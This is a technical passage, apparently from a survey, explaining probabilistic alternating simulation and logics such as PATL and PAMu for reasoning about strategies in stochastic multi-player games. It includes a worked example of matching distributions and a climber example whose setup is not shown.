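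Changing only the strategies can also make two logics incomparable. Berthon and colleagues show this for PATL and NatPATL, which limits the length of the rules that describe a strategy. Each logic can distinguish models that the other cannot. The proof adapts an earlier argument about deterministic games, replacing a guarantee with a probability threshold of 1.

*Probabilistic alternating simulation* compares two states without using formulas. Zhang and Pang defined it in 2010 for a player 1 who acts against a player 2. A state t simulates a state s if the same propositions are true in both and the following holds:

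1. For every randomised move of player 1 in s, player 1 has a randomised move in t,
2. such that for every reply of player 2 in t, player 2 has a reply in s,
3. and the distribution over next states that results in t matches the one that results in s.

Two distributions match if the probability of each state in the first can be divided among states in the second that simulate it. Suppose s₁ and s₂ each have probability 1/2, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ each have 1/3. If t₁ and t₂ simulate s₁, and t₂ and t₃ simulate s₂, the distributions match because s₁ can give 1/3 to t₁ and 1/6 to t₂, and s₂ can give 1/6 to t₂ and 1/3 to t₃.

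The second camp simulates the first because it offers the same moves and one more. The first does not simulate the second. Matching the guided attempt would require reaching the summit with probability 1/2 without any risk of a fall, which no mixture of waiting and risky attempts achieves. PAMu can express this difference with the formula

⟨⟨climber⟩⟩([1/2, summit] ⊕ [1/2, camp]).

It means that the climber can make half of the next distribution lie on the summit and the other half in a camp.

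In their 2019 paper, Zhang and Pang prove that t simulates s exactly when every PAMu formula true in s is also true in t. The result still holds for formulas without fixed points. If t fails to simulate s in a finite game, a difference shows up within a bounded number of steps, which a formula can describe one by one. Deng and Van Glabbeek, in *Characterising probabilistic processes logically*, had proved a similar result for probabilistic processes without opposing players. A single formula still needs fixed points to express "eventually" in games of every size.

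Simulation also preserves many PATL guarantees, so an engineer can prove a guarantee in a simple model and transfer it to a more detailed one that simulates it. Zhang and Pang's 2010 result covers formulas that negate only propositions and place only lower bounds on what player 1 can achieve. For "until" without a deadline, it covers "more than r" but not "at least r", because a player may have no strategy that achieves the value of the game.
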